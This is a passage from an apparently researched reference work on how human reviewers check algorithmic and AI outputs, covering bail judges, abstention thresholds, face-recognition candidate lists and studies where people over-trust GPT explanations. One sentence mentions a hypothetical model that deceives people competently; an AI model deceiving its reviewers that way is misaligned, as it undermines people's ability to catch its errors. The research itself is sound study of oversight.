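Bail records have the same gap, since nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to estimate this behavior. They studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

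A judge might overrule the algorithm because they want more people released, without thinking that it has misjudged anyone. To account for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 85% it scored as safest. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but uses a different cutoff gets the same result as the algorithm, so any difference must come from ranking defendants differently.

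The missing outcomes were hard to estimate. Within a given shift, the court's rota assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm would release. Repeating this at other score cut-offs gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

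About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the usual rate. An estimated 69% of judges, with a standard error of 14 points, did worse than choosing whom to release at random. The 90% figure is firmer, since it stayed at 87% or more when the researchers relied less on extrapolation and at 91% when they weighted offences by their cost to society.

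The judges found it so hard partly because few of the defendants whom the algorithm would release cause trouble. If 13.8% of them go on to miss court or face another arrest, about six cause no trouble for each one who does. If both kinds of mistake count equally, a judge who detains some of these defendants improves accuracy only by being more than six times as likely to detain one who would cause trouble as one who wouldn't, and few people can predict behaviour that well from a short report.

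The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so their success wasn't just luck. They did not overrule the algorithm less often than their colleagues, so counting overrides would not have shown a manager which judges were good at them.

### What the better reviewers knew

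Both the screeners and the judges had information that the software lacked, which is the usual reason for keeping a person in charge. The screeners' information was directly relevant to the tool's fault, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records to see the history that the tool had misread as zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start with the tool would do as well.

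The judges had a report that included details the algorithm didn't use, such as the full charges, the defendant's address, whether they had a telephone, and warnings from pretrial staff. Most judges did worse with this extra information than they would have done without it. Angelova and colleagues showed this by training a model to imitate the release decisions of the more and less skilled judges, using only the facts the algorithm had. The two imitations performed almost identically, so both groups must have handled the shared facts in much the same way. The skilled judges did better than their imitation and the less skilled judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the groups differed in how they used the extra information.

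Less skilled judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong sign of risk. They were more lenient than skilled judges towards defendants with staff warnings on file, although those warnings did predict trouble. They also reacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, less skilled judges put more weight than skilled judges on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, substance abuse and money.

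Some of the skilled judges' success may come from the conditions they set on release rather than from better prediction. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If those measures work, they would lower misconduct among the people released even if the judge was no better than the algorithm at choosing them. The practical value would be the same, but other judges could set the same conditions without any special insight into defendants.

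Research on other professions also suggests that the reviewer's knowledge matters. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overruled a recommendation ended up with worse hires. In another, most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat could not be justified by measurable differences between patients. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more about when a guideline doesn't fit. Radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions did not make more correct decisions on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient.

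Doctors have less to add when a model performs well without them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, doctors without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The trial gives no repair or damage rate because it tested doctors with an AI assistant rather than asking them to correct its finished answers. But knowledge that only the doctor has can add little to a score of 92%, and the doctors would have done much better by adopting the model's answers.

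The reviewers in the 2019 question-answering experiment were in a weaker position than any of these professionals, because the right answer sometimes depended on parts of the page that the system had processed but they had not seen.

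## Deciding whether to answer or to say "I don't know"

Reviewers who lack the information to check an answer can avoid a mistake by abstaining. Whether they should abstain depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer.

### How sure a reviewer needs to be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)c points on average. The reviewer should answer when that figure is above zero, which rearranges to:

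p > c / (1 + c)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. It is 50% when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns (c = 1), and 90% when a wrong answer loses nine times as much (c = 9).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With no penalty for wrong answers, even a random guess is at least as good as a blank. A penalty of one third of a mark suits an exam with four options per question, because a random guess then gains nothing on average. A candidate who can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing, though the guess will probably be wrong.

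In the invented example, 47% of the reviewer's extra answers were right. This is just under the threshold for c = 1, so review slightly lowered the score under that rule.

Leaving a blank may also do harm, such as delaying treatment. If a blank loses d points, the threshold falls to (c − d) / (1 + c). With c = 9 and d = 4, for example, a reviewer should answer when more than 50% confident, instead of 90%.

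C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, and machine-learning researchers now call the freedom to abstain a "reject option". In the version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a wrong prediction has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a smaller penalty, r. The system should reject a case when its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − r or less. This is the same threshold on a different scale. Compared with a right answer, a blank loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + c, so dividing both by 1 + c gives r = 1 / (1 + c).

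Chow's rule gives the best possible result when the probabilities are known, but a reviewer can only estimate them, and the estimates are better in some cases than in others. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the available information doesn't settle the answer. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data. Both reasons apply to people. A lawyer who has read hundreds of similar clauses may still find one ambiguous, and "about 50%" may then be a sound estimate. The same lawyer's confidence about a contract from an unfamiliar legal system deserves less trust, because it is based on experience with other contracts.

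### The lower threshold for F1

F1 has no explicit penalty for wrong answers, but its formula implies one. If R is the number of right answers, A the number of answers given and N the number of answerable cases, F1 is 2R / (A + N). One more answer adds 1 to A and, on average, p to R. The new score is higher if:

(R + p) / (A + N + 1) > R / (A + N)

This simplifies to p > R / (A + N), which is half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 60% can therefore raise its score by adding answers with only a 31% chance of being right.

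*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved the corresponding result for yes-or-no labels. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Since F1 can't exceed 100%, this threshold can't exceed 50%, however harmful a wrong answer would be.

The threshold also depends on the other cases in the test. In one example from Lipton and colleagues, a label with a 10% chance of being right is worth giving if it is the most likely label in the batch. In a large batch where every other label has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 67%, so the same label would need at least a 33% chance to be worth giving. Lipton and colleagues also show that a classifier that can't tell cases apart maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything positive. Similarly, a reviewer who couldn't tell good candidates from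 bad ones would maximise F1 by never abstaining.

In the invented example, the system's F1 of 62% gives a threshold of 31%, which the reviewer's extra answers easily passed. A manager who judged the reviewer by F1 would have approved of them, while one who deducted a point for each mistake would have preferred the blanks.

### The 2019 reviewers' extra answers

The same test can be applied to the people who checked Google's question-answering system in 2019. Börschinger and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers' extra answers were right, so the figures below are this reference's own calculation from their published precision and recall. Since recall divided by precision gives the number of answers per 100 answerable questions, the share of net extra answers that were right is:

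(change in recall) / (change in recall ÷ precision)

With context, the system gave 47.2 / 0.601 = 78.5 answers. The average person gave 50.9 / 0.489 = 104.1, and the best person gave 59.1 / 0.527 = 112.1.

- Average person: 3.7 / 25.6 = 14%
- Best person: 11.9 / 33.6 = 35%

The system's F1 was 52.9%, so an extra answer needed about a 26% chance of being correct to raise it. The best person's extra answers were correct more often than that, but the average person's weren't. The table repeats the calculation for the other conditions.

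| Condition | Threshold for F1 | Average person's extra answers right | Best person's extra answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 25% | None (recall fell) | 7% |
| With context | 26% | 14% | 35% |
| With new questions | 31% | 1% | 38% |

These are net figures, so they include swapped answers as well as new ones. A reviewer who replaces one of the system's wrong answers with a right one raises recall without increasing the number of answers. Börschinger and colleagues say that such corrections were less common than right answers to questions the system had left blank. But if the best person's gain with context included just three such corrections, only about 26% of the 33.6 additional answers would have been right, no better than the threshold. The average person could also have replaced some of the system's right answers with wrong ones, in which case more than 14% of the new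 answers were right.

An average is also a poor guide to the last few answers. The best person's 35% may combine some answers that were nearly certain to be right with others that had almost no chance. If so, leaving out the weakest would have raised F1 further.

The threshold of 26% is lenient because it corresponds to a penalty for a wrong answer of about a third of the reward for a right one. The best person's extra answers would have been worthwhile only if the penalty were less than 0.55 of the reward, and the average person's only if it were less than about 0.17. For most purposes outside casual search, both answered too often.

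People did use the option to abstain. If the sample had the same share of unanswerable questions as the whole collection (51%), the average person abstained on about 49% of questions and the system on about 62%. The average person's rate was therefore close to the share of unanswerable questions. That would be right only for someone who always knew which questions had answers, because anyone less certain has to leave some answerable questions blank as well.

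### Lists that may not contain the right answer

Passport officers face a similar choice when they use face recognition software to look for fraud. The software compares an applicant's photograph with a database of existing passports and returns the most similar faces, which usually all belong to other people. An officer decides whether any of them is the applicant's, which could mean that the applicant already has a passport under another name.

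White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, based a test on this work, using real Australian passport photographs. Each list had eight faces chosen by commercial software from a database of more than a million. Half of the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant, often taken several years before. Participants either picked a face or said the person wasn't there. They didn't know how many lists contained a match.

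Twenty-four passport officers who reviewed such lists as one of many duties were right on 48.1% of lists, and 48 students and members of the public were right on 47.6%. Half the lists had no match, so always answering "not there" would have scored 50%. Accuracy is a poor guide to the officers' value, because that strategy would have caught no fraud. But the officers wrongly picked someone from lists with no match more often than they found the match in lists that had one.

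Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. They picked the wrong face less often than the other groups, whether or not the applicant was on the list, but missed about as many true matches. If they had only demanded more certainty before choosing, they should have missed more. White and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups in their overall tendency to choose a face. The examiners seem to have been better at telling faces apart, rather than more willing to abstain.

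Years of employment did not predict accuracy within either group of staff, so practice alone doesn't explain this skill. Some people may have more aptitude. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) report that seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, scored 76% on the same kind of test, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners was not statistically significant.

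Half the lists in these tests contain a match, far more than in normal work. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. If a reviewer picked a face on half the lists without a match, and found half of the real matches, about 400 innocent applicants would come under suspicion for every fraud caught. Officers probably pick less readily at work, where matches are rare. But a likeness that justifies a pick in these tests is much weaker evidence of a match at a passport office.

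Untrained volunteers have also picked faces from lists that did not include the right person. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), about 150 people compared a robbery suspect's photograph with three faces that software had supposedly found. None was the suspect. Participants could answer "none of them", but 74% picked someone in one of the two tasks and 57% did in the other.

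The 74% is less striking than it looks, because some participants may have picked a face out of carelessness rather than reluctance to abstain. Someone clicking at random among three faces and "none of them" would pick a face 75% of the time, and 128 of the 149 participants made at least two errors on a six-item attention check. But they can't all have clicked at random, because their ratings of how similar the faces looked varied with the score shown beside each face.

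Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, used lists of 50 faces, like those in the Italian police's system. Their 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it on ten lists, five of which didn't contain it. On those five, they wrongly picked someone 28% to 41% of the time, depending on the arrangement of faces on the screen. They made this mistake less often than people who saw Stewart and Kukucka's lists of three, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to list length.

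One likely difference is how closely the wrong faces resembled the right one. White and colleagues suspect that searching millions of photographs made their test harder, because a large database contains more people who look like the applicant. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* raises the same concern about fingerprint databases. A larger database is more likely to contain the true source of a print, but also a near match from someone else. The best-known error from such a search is the FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, in 2004. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) reports that the later review attributed the error to confirmation bias and an unusual similarity between the prints, among other factors.

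Itiel Dror and colleagues tested how fingerprint examiners use candidate lists by slipping altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. The researchers changed the order of the candidates, and only some lists contained the matching print. According to Stewart and Kukucka, examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and declared it a match more often, whether it was one or not. So a candidate list can still sway trained examiners, even when "no match" is a routine answer.

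### Why people answer when they should abstain

Börschinger and colleagues describe people as reluctant to say "I don't know". This description fits their results but doesn't explain them, and the experiments above support some explanations better than others.

The simplest explanation for over-answering is the absence of a penalty. If nobody tells reviewers that a wrong answer is worse than a blank, guessing is reasonable. Koriat and Goldsmith's work on memory supports this, since people withheld more answers when they had a stronger incentive to be accurate. Professionals may not have a stated threshold either. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* describes examiners making discretionary decisions with few standard criteria, and disagreeing with each other and with their own earlier judgements. But none of the candidate-list experiments varied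 the penalty, so they can't show how much a penalty would reduce over-answering.

Participants in the face experiments could always reject the whole list, so a missing abstain option can't explain their picks. Time pressure can't explain all of them either. White and colleagues gave participants 18 seconds per list in the experiment with passport staff, but students in an earlier experiment had no such limit and still got more than half of the lists wrong.

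White's participants had no way to say "I can't tell". Even when in real doubt, they had to pick a face or declare that the person wasn't there, and both are claims about the applicant. At work, abstaining may also mean writing a justification or passing the case to a busy colleague. It's plausible that these extra steps push people towards an answer, but the experiments here didn't test it.

There is some evidence that presenting the task as a choice from a list matters. In eyewitness research, a common explanation for wrong picks is that witnesses compare the faces with each other and choose the closest match, without considering whether it is close enough. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of candidate lists as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". Most faces in a police line-up belong to people known to be innocent, so picking one of them is recognisably a mistake. Wrong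 picks from a software-generated list can't be recognised this way, because everyone on it is a possible suspect.

In Naser and colleagues' experiment, people made the fewest wrong picks (28%) when they saw a whole group of faces together, and the most (40% and 41%) when they saw them singly or in fours. This conflicts with Stewart and Kukucka's recommendation to show faces one at a time, which should help if people are choosing the closest face. Naser and colleagues suggest that searching for a face differs from remembering a culprit, though their participants also had to memorise the face. The experiment had only 20 people in each combination of layout and instructions, so the result needs repeating before anyone redesigns a screen around it.

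The wish to appear competent is the most speculative explanation. Most of Stewart and Kukucka's participants still picked someone, even though they were anonymous online workers with no professional reputation to protect, so the explanation fits them less well than it would an expert in front of a client. They may have had a related motive, to look as if they had done the task properly, but the study didn't measure it.

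All of these explanations assume a low threshold for answering, but people may have believed their wrong answers. White and colleagues' comparison of examiners with other staff favours this view for faces, since the better group differed in skill rather than in willingness to choose.

### Penalties, pay and degrees of certainty

An organisation can also use the threshold formula to choose a penalty. If it wants reviewers to answer only when they are more than t sure, a wrong answer should lose t / (1 − t) points. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and one of 80% needs 4. Telling reviewers the threshold in plain words may have much of the same effect, as long as their managers don't assess them in a way that contradicts it.

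Penalties are harder to apply to pay, because few people would accept a job in which they might end up owing money. Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou devised a payment scheme that avoids this problem for people paid to label data online. The worker starts with a small sum and may skip any question. The employer knows the answers to a few of the questions and uses only those to set the payment. Each right answer among them doubles the sum, each skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

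Suppose the sum starts at 10 cents and there are three such questions. A worker who gets all three right earns 80 cents, one who gets two right and skips the other earns 40 cents, and one who gets any wrong earns nothing. Answering multiplies the expected payment by 2p, while skipping multiplies it by 1, so a worker who wants the highest average payment should answer only when p is above 50%. To set the threshold at t, the employer multiplies by 1 / t instead of 2. With a threshold of 90%, each right answer raises the payment by about 11%.

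Few people care only about their average payout, though. Someone who has probably built up 40 cents may prefer to keep it rather than take a 60% chance of 80 cents, which is worth 48 cents on average. Cautious workers will therefore skip more often than the formula was designed to encourage. The scheme also relies on the employer having questions with undisputed answers, and a disputed label like those in the 2019 experiment could cost a careful worker everything they had built up.

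Neither kind of incentive corrects over-confidence. The over-confident reviewer in the invented example, who felt 85% sure, would expect each extra answer to multiply the payment by 1.7, but the actual average would be about 0.93. That reviewer would abstain only if the penalty exceeded 5.7 points, and at that level a well-calibrated colleague whose answers were right 80% of the time would abstain too.

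Letting reviewers state how sure they are separates their judgement of the evidence from the decision to act on it. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) gave 114 students a version of the passport task in which they rated each face from "certain nonmatch" to "certain match", with "unsure" in the middle. The researchers note that organisations use such scales so that they can move the decision threshold as the risk changes. For instance, a passport office could send every "probably match" for a second look, but refuse a passport only after a "certain match" and further checks.

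Someone still has to decide what the middle of the scale means. When Balsdon and colleagues converted the ratings into yes-or-no decisions, they counted "unsure" as a match. That makes sense in a search for possible fraud, where an unsure reviewer should probably raise the case with someone, but it would be alarming in a criminal trial. Someone also has to check the labels against results. If "probably match" is right 60% of the time, it falls below the threshold for any penalty above 1.5.

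Systems may not use these ratings well. Freethink's *Is human uncertainty the key to improving AI?* describes a 2023 experiment led by Katherine Collins at Cambridge, in which people labelled features of birds in photographs, such as wing shape, and rated the plausibility of each label from 0 to 100. An AI model then used the labels to improve its predictions. Training the model on uncertain labels reduced some of the damage from human mistakes, but people's uncertainty sometimes helped the model and sometimes made it worse. In related tests with simulated uncertainty, models trained only on confident corrections did worse as the uncertainty grew.

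It may also help if the system shows how certain it is. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Some saw only the software's verdict, "match" or "mismatch", which doesn't show how far the similarity score was from the cut-off. They soon leaned towards answering "match", and were relatively over-confident about pairs close to the cut-off. The lean was smaller and took longer to appear among people who saw a similarity score.

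### Too much abstention

Reviewers can also withhold too much. In the 2019 experiment, they rejected an answer that annotators had accepted to a question about who fought in the English Civil War and what it was about. The answer named the Parliamentarians and Royalists and said they fought over the manner of England's government. Börschinger and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may have found it superficial. That criticism is fair, but it is a poor reason to give the user no answer.

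A heavy penalty makes this failure more likely. With c = 9, a reviewer should withhold ten answers that each have an 80% chance of being right, which on average loses eight right answers to avoid two wrong ones. This is sensible if a mistake matters nine times as much as a right answer. If the organisation chose 9 only because it seemed strict enough, and the true figure is nearer 2, it loses useful answers.

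Forensic examiners are already very cautious about naming someone. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a study in which 226 examiners made 12,279 decisions about palm prints. They wrongly declared a match in 0.7% of the relevant comparisons and wrongly ruled one out in 9.5%. The review reports the same preference across earlier studies. This caution reflects the harm of accusing an innocent person, but Gibb and Riemen point out that a missed match can leave an offender free to commit more crimes.

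Those wrong exclusions were definite answers, though ruling out a match may look like the safe choice. A wrong exclusion can remove the right person from an investigation. An examiner who can't decide can instead report that the comparison is inconclusive, which leaves the question open. Similarly, a passport officer who answers "none of these" clears the applicant, while answering "I can't tell" gives someone else a reason to look again.

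## Why reviewers accept plausible wrong answers

Reviewers can only reject or withhold an answer they have begun to doubt, and many wrong answers give them little reason to doubt. These answers are of the right kind, come with reasons, and fit most of what the reviewer already knows. Acceptance can then build in steps. The reviewer starts from the AI's answer, notices details that support it, and treats a well-written explanation as evidence and a second source's agreement as confirmation. The reviewer ends up more confident, whether or not the answer is right. No single experiment tests the whole sequence, but several test parts of it.

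### Searching from the AI's answer

Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on later judgement, and confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and remember information that supports an existing belief. In a review step, anchoring can lead to confirmation bias when the reviewer adopts the AI's answer as a working belief and then looks for support for it while checking.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether careful checking prevents this. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancer estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final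 estimate. The freelancers knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

After the research, people were on average more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of the freelancers who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. The research helped somewhat, because people moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones. But their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, and they could have scored 75% by copying the model every time.

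One of the Lojban questions suggests how looking things up can mislead a reviewer. Reviewers had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed only in the verb. GPT-4's answer went through the sentence piece by piece, starting with the words for "At the funeral, I", which were identical in both options. A reviewer who looks these up and finds that GPT-4 translated them correctly may well trust the answer more, but has learned nothing about which option is right. Most of the claims in a long answer can be true even when its conclusion is false. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people generally became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

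Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the funeral sentence, the suggestion was to check those same opening words. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and the freelancers who received the lists did no better than the others.

Rising confidence doesn't prove bias, though. Someone who knows a source is usually right and finds no evidence against its answer in 20 minutes should become more confident in that answer, and will sometimes be wrong. Web searches may also help least on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. A better test would compare people who saw the model's answer with people who did the same research without it.

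A separate group of ten people worked without AI. Their average accuracy was 73%, similar to that of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the answers held good researchers back and helped poor ones by pulling both towards the model's accuracy, but ten people are too few to establish this.

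### Explanations that look like evidence

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already made the missing comparison on a simpler task in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers to judge whether factual claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia. One true example was "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons." Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true.

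There were five groups of 16 workers. One saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search system. A third saw a short explanation in which GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, used the same passages to judge whether the claim was true. The fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, and the fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows the workers' accuracy separately for the claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly and those it judged incorrectly, including for groups that never saw its verdict.

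| What the workers saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Where GPT-3.5 was wrong, people with no help were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and people who read its explanation were right less often. This doesn't show in the overall scores. Accuracy was 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages, and the explanation cut the time per claim from 2.5 minutes to 1.0. An organisation that compared only overall accuracy and time would choose the explanation.

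The workers who read explanations corrected 35% of GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts and wrongly changed 13% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.7. When a system is 78% accurate, that ratio must be about 3.5 for the corrections to offset the new errors, so the workers would have done better by accepting every verdict, much like the freelancers with GPT-4.

People who had both the passages and the explanation could check one against the other, and most said they based their judgement on the passages. They still scored 43% where the explanation was wrong, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. With 16 people in each group and wide variation between individuals, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a wrong explanation can make people's judgements worse even when the evidence against it is on the same screen.

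Workers who trusted a wrong explanation often wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected one had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. A reader who knows nothing about Hughes can catch this mistake, but only because the explanation contradicts the label.

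Recchia and colleagues found the same dependence on contradictions in another experiment, in which 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. The model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one of the four, and only 72 people (38%) got that question right. For 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 40 had drawn contradictory statements out of the model or worked out the answer by asking in different ways. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose wrong answers were consistent, or one that deceived people competently. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less than GPT-3.5 did, so their remaining errors may be harder to catch this way.

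Explanations for both sides of a claim reduced the harm from wrong verdicts but also the benefit from right ones. GPT-3.5 could argue well for a false claim. For example, one claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in history for games won. He was fifth, but the supporting explanation repeated that he was third.

It's less clear how much the writing itself matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept automated advice, but found no clinical study that tested this directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that research on doctors who use language models has mostly measured whether diagnoses were correct and neglected how the explanations influenced the doctors.

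### What trivia players trusted

Online workers judging unfamiliar claims have little knowledge to test a persuasive explanation against. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Maharshi Gor and colleagues studied much more knowledgeable people by running two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players. The players formed nine teams and played 24 games with 16 AI agents, which entrants to an open competition had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

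One part of the game closely resembled a review step. A team discussed a question and recorded its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. The team could keep its answer, adopt an agent's answer or think of a new one. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two agents at random would have given 59.4%, and choosing the correct agent whenever either was right would have given 77.6%. The teams did better than even a perfect judge of the two agents, partly because they knew some answers that both agents got wrong. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together did not beat the better of the two working alone.

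The researchers also examined which explanations the players trusted. They measured 57 features of each explanation, such as its length and whether it contained quotation marks. They then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the agent was right and which of two explanations a team would choose.

| Predicted that the agent was right | Accuracy | Predicted that players would choose it | Accuracy |
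|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the question | 76% | Quotation marks | 70% |
| Specific clues cited as evidence | 74% | Similarity in meaning to the question | 66% |
| Knowledge of the subject | 74% | Words shared with the question | 63% |
| Coherent reasoning | 72% | | |

The players' choices followed features visible at a glance. The reviewers in the 2019 question-answering experiment made a similar mistake when they accepted a snippet about a vampire because it shared the word "humanity" with the question. Citing specific clues was the only feature that ranked high for both predictions. In one game, an agent with 95% confidence agreed with the team's own guess, while the other agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player said they trusted the second agent's citation more because it referred to the text of the question. The team switched to the second agent's answer,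 which was correct.

The contrast between the two lists may overstate the players' poor judgement. GPT-4o, a language model, rated the explanations on all four features in the left-hand column. If GPT-4o could answer a question correctly, it probably rated the reasoning behind that answer as more coherent, so its ratings may partly reflect whether the agent's answer matched its own. Players who didn't know the answer couldn't judge the reasoning that way. The 76% is also less impressive than it looks, because always predicting that the agent was right would have been correct about 59% of the time.

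### Agreement taken for confirmation

Players seldom cited an explanation as their reason for changing an answer. When they revised an answer and had a real choice to make, they followed the agreement of the two agents in 55% of cases, their own knowledge in 34%, explanations in about 4% and confidence scores in about 2%.

All the revisions that followed the agents' agreement were right, but this result makes agreement look more reliable than it is, because the researchers counted only cases in which the team or at least one agent had the right answer. They left out cases in which the team was wrong and both agents agreed on a different wrong answer, which is where trusting agreement does the most harm.

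Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose two agents are each right 60% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both are right on 36% of questions and both give the same wrong answer on only 1.6%, so when they agree they are right about 96% of the time. If the second agent always copies the first, they agree on every question but are right on only 60%. Real agents fall somewhere in between. Several agents in the tournament used the same or closely related models, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

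A reviewer's own guess can also seem like an independent source. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports how often teams kept a wrong answer when an agent had offered the right one (under-reliance) and how often they dropped a right answer for an agent's wrong one (over-reliance). The last column gives the number of decisions each rate is based on.

| Error | Situation | Rate | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
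| Kept a wrong answer | All cases with a right answer on offer | 3.9% | 998 |
| | One agent had repeated the team's wrong answer | 64.5% | 31 |
| | Neither agent had repeated it | 2.0% | 967 |
| Dropped a right answer | All cases where the team began with a right answer | 1.7% | 666 |
| | An agent had backed the team | 0.5% | 604 |
| | Neither agent had backed the team | 12.9% | 62 |

The two totals add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the study, so the rates are best treated as approximate.

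In 31 cases, one agent supported the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%). The 31 cases made up 3% of the opportunities for this error but produced about half of the roughly 39 errors. Teams seem to have counted their own guess as a second vote for the wrong answer, although they may have gone wrong for the same reason as the agent that agreed with them. Confident teams kept their answer in 17 of 21 such cases, and unsure teams did so in 3 of 10.

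Being contradicted had a smaller effect. The over-reliance rate of 12.9% (8 of 62 decisions) appears to cover all cases in which neither agent backed the team's right answer. The researchers write that over-reliance rose above 10% when both agents agreed on a wrong answer, but in the 421 cases where the team began with a right answer and the agents agreed with each other, no team dropped it. A lack of support, rather than two agents making the same mistake, seems to have unsettled these players.

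### Doctors given wrong advice

Wrong suggestions can badly mislead even doctors, who have professional training and strong reasons to be careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

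| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly with a right suggestion | Graded correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

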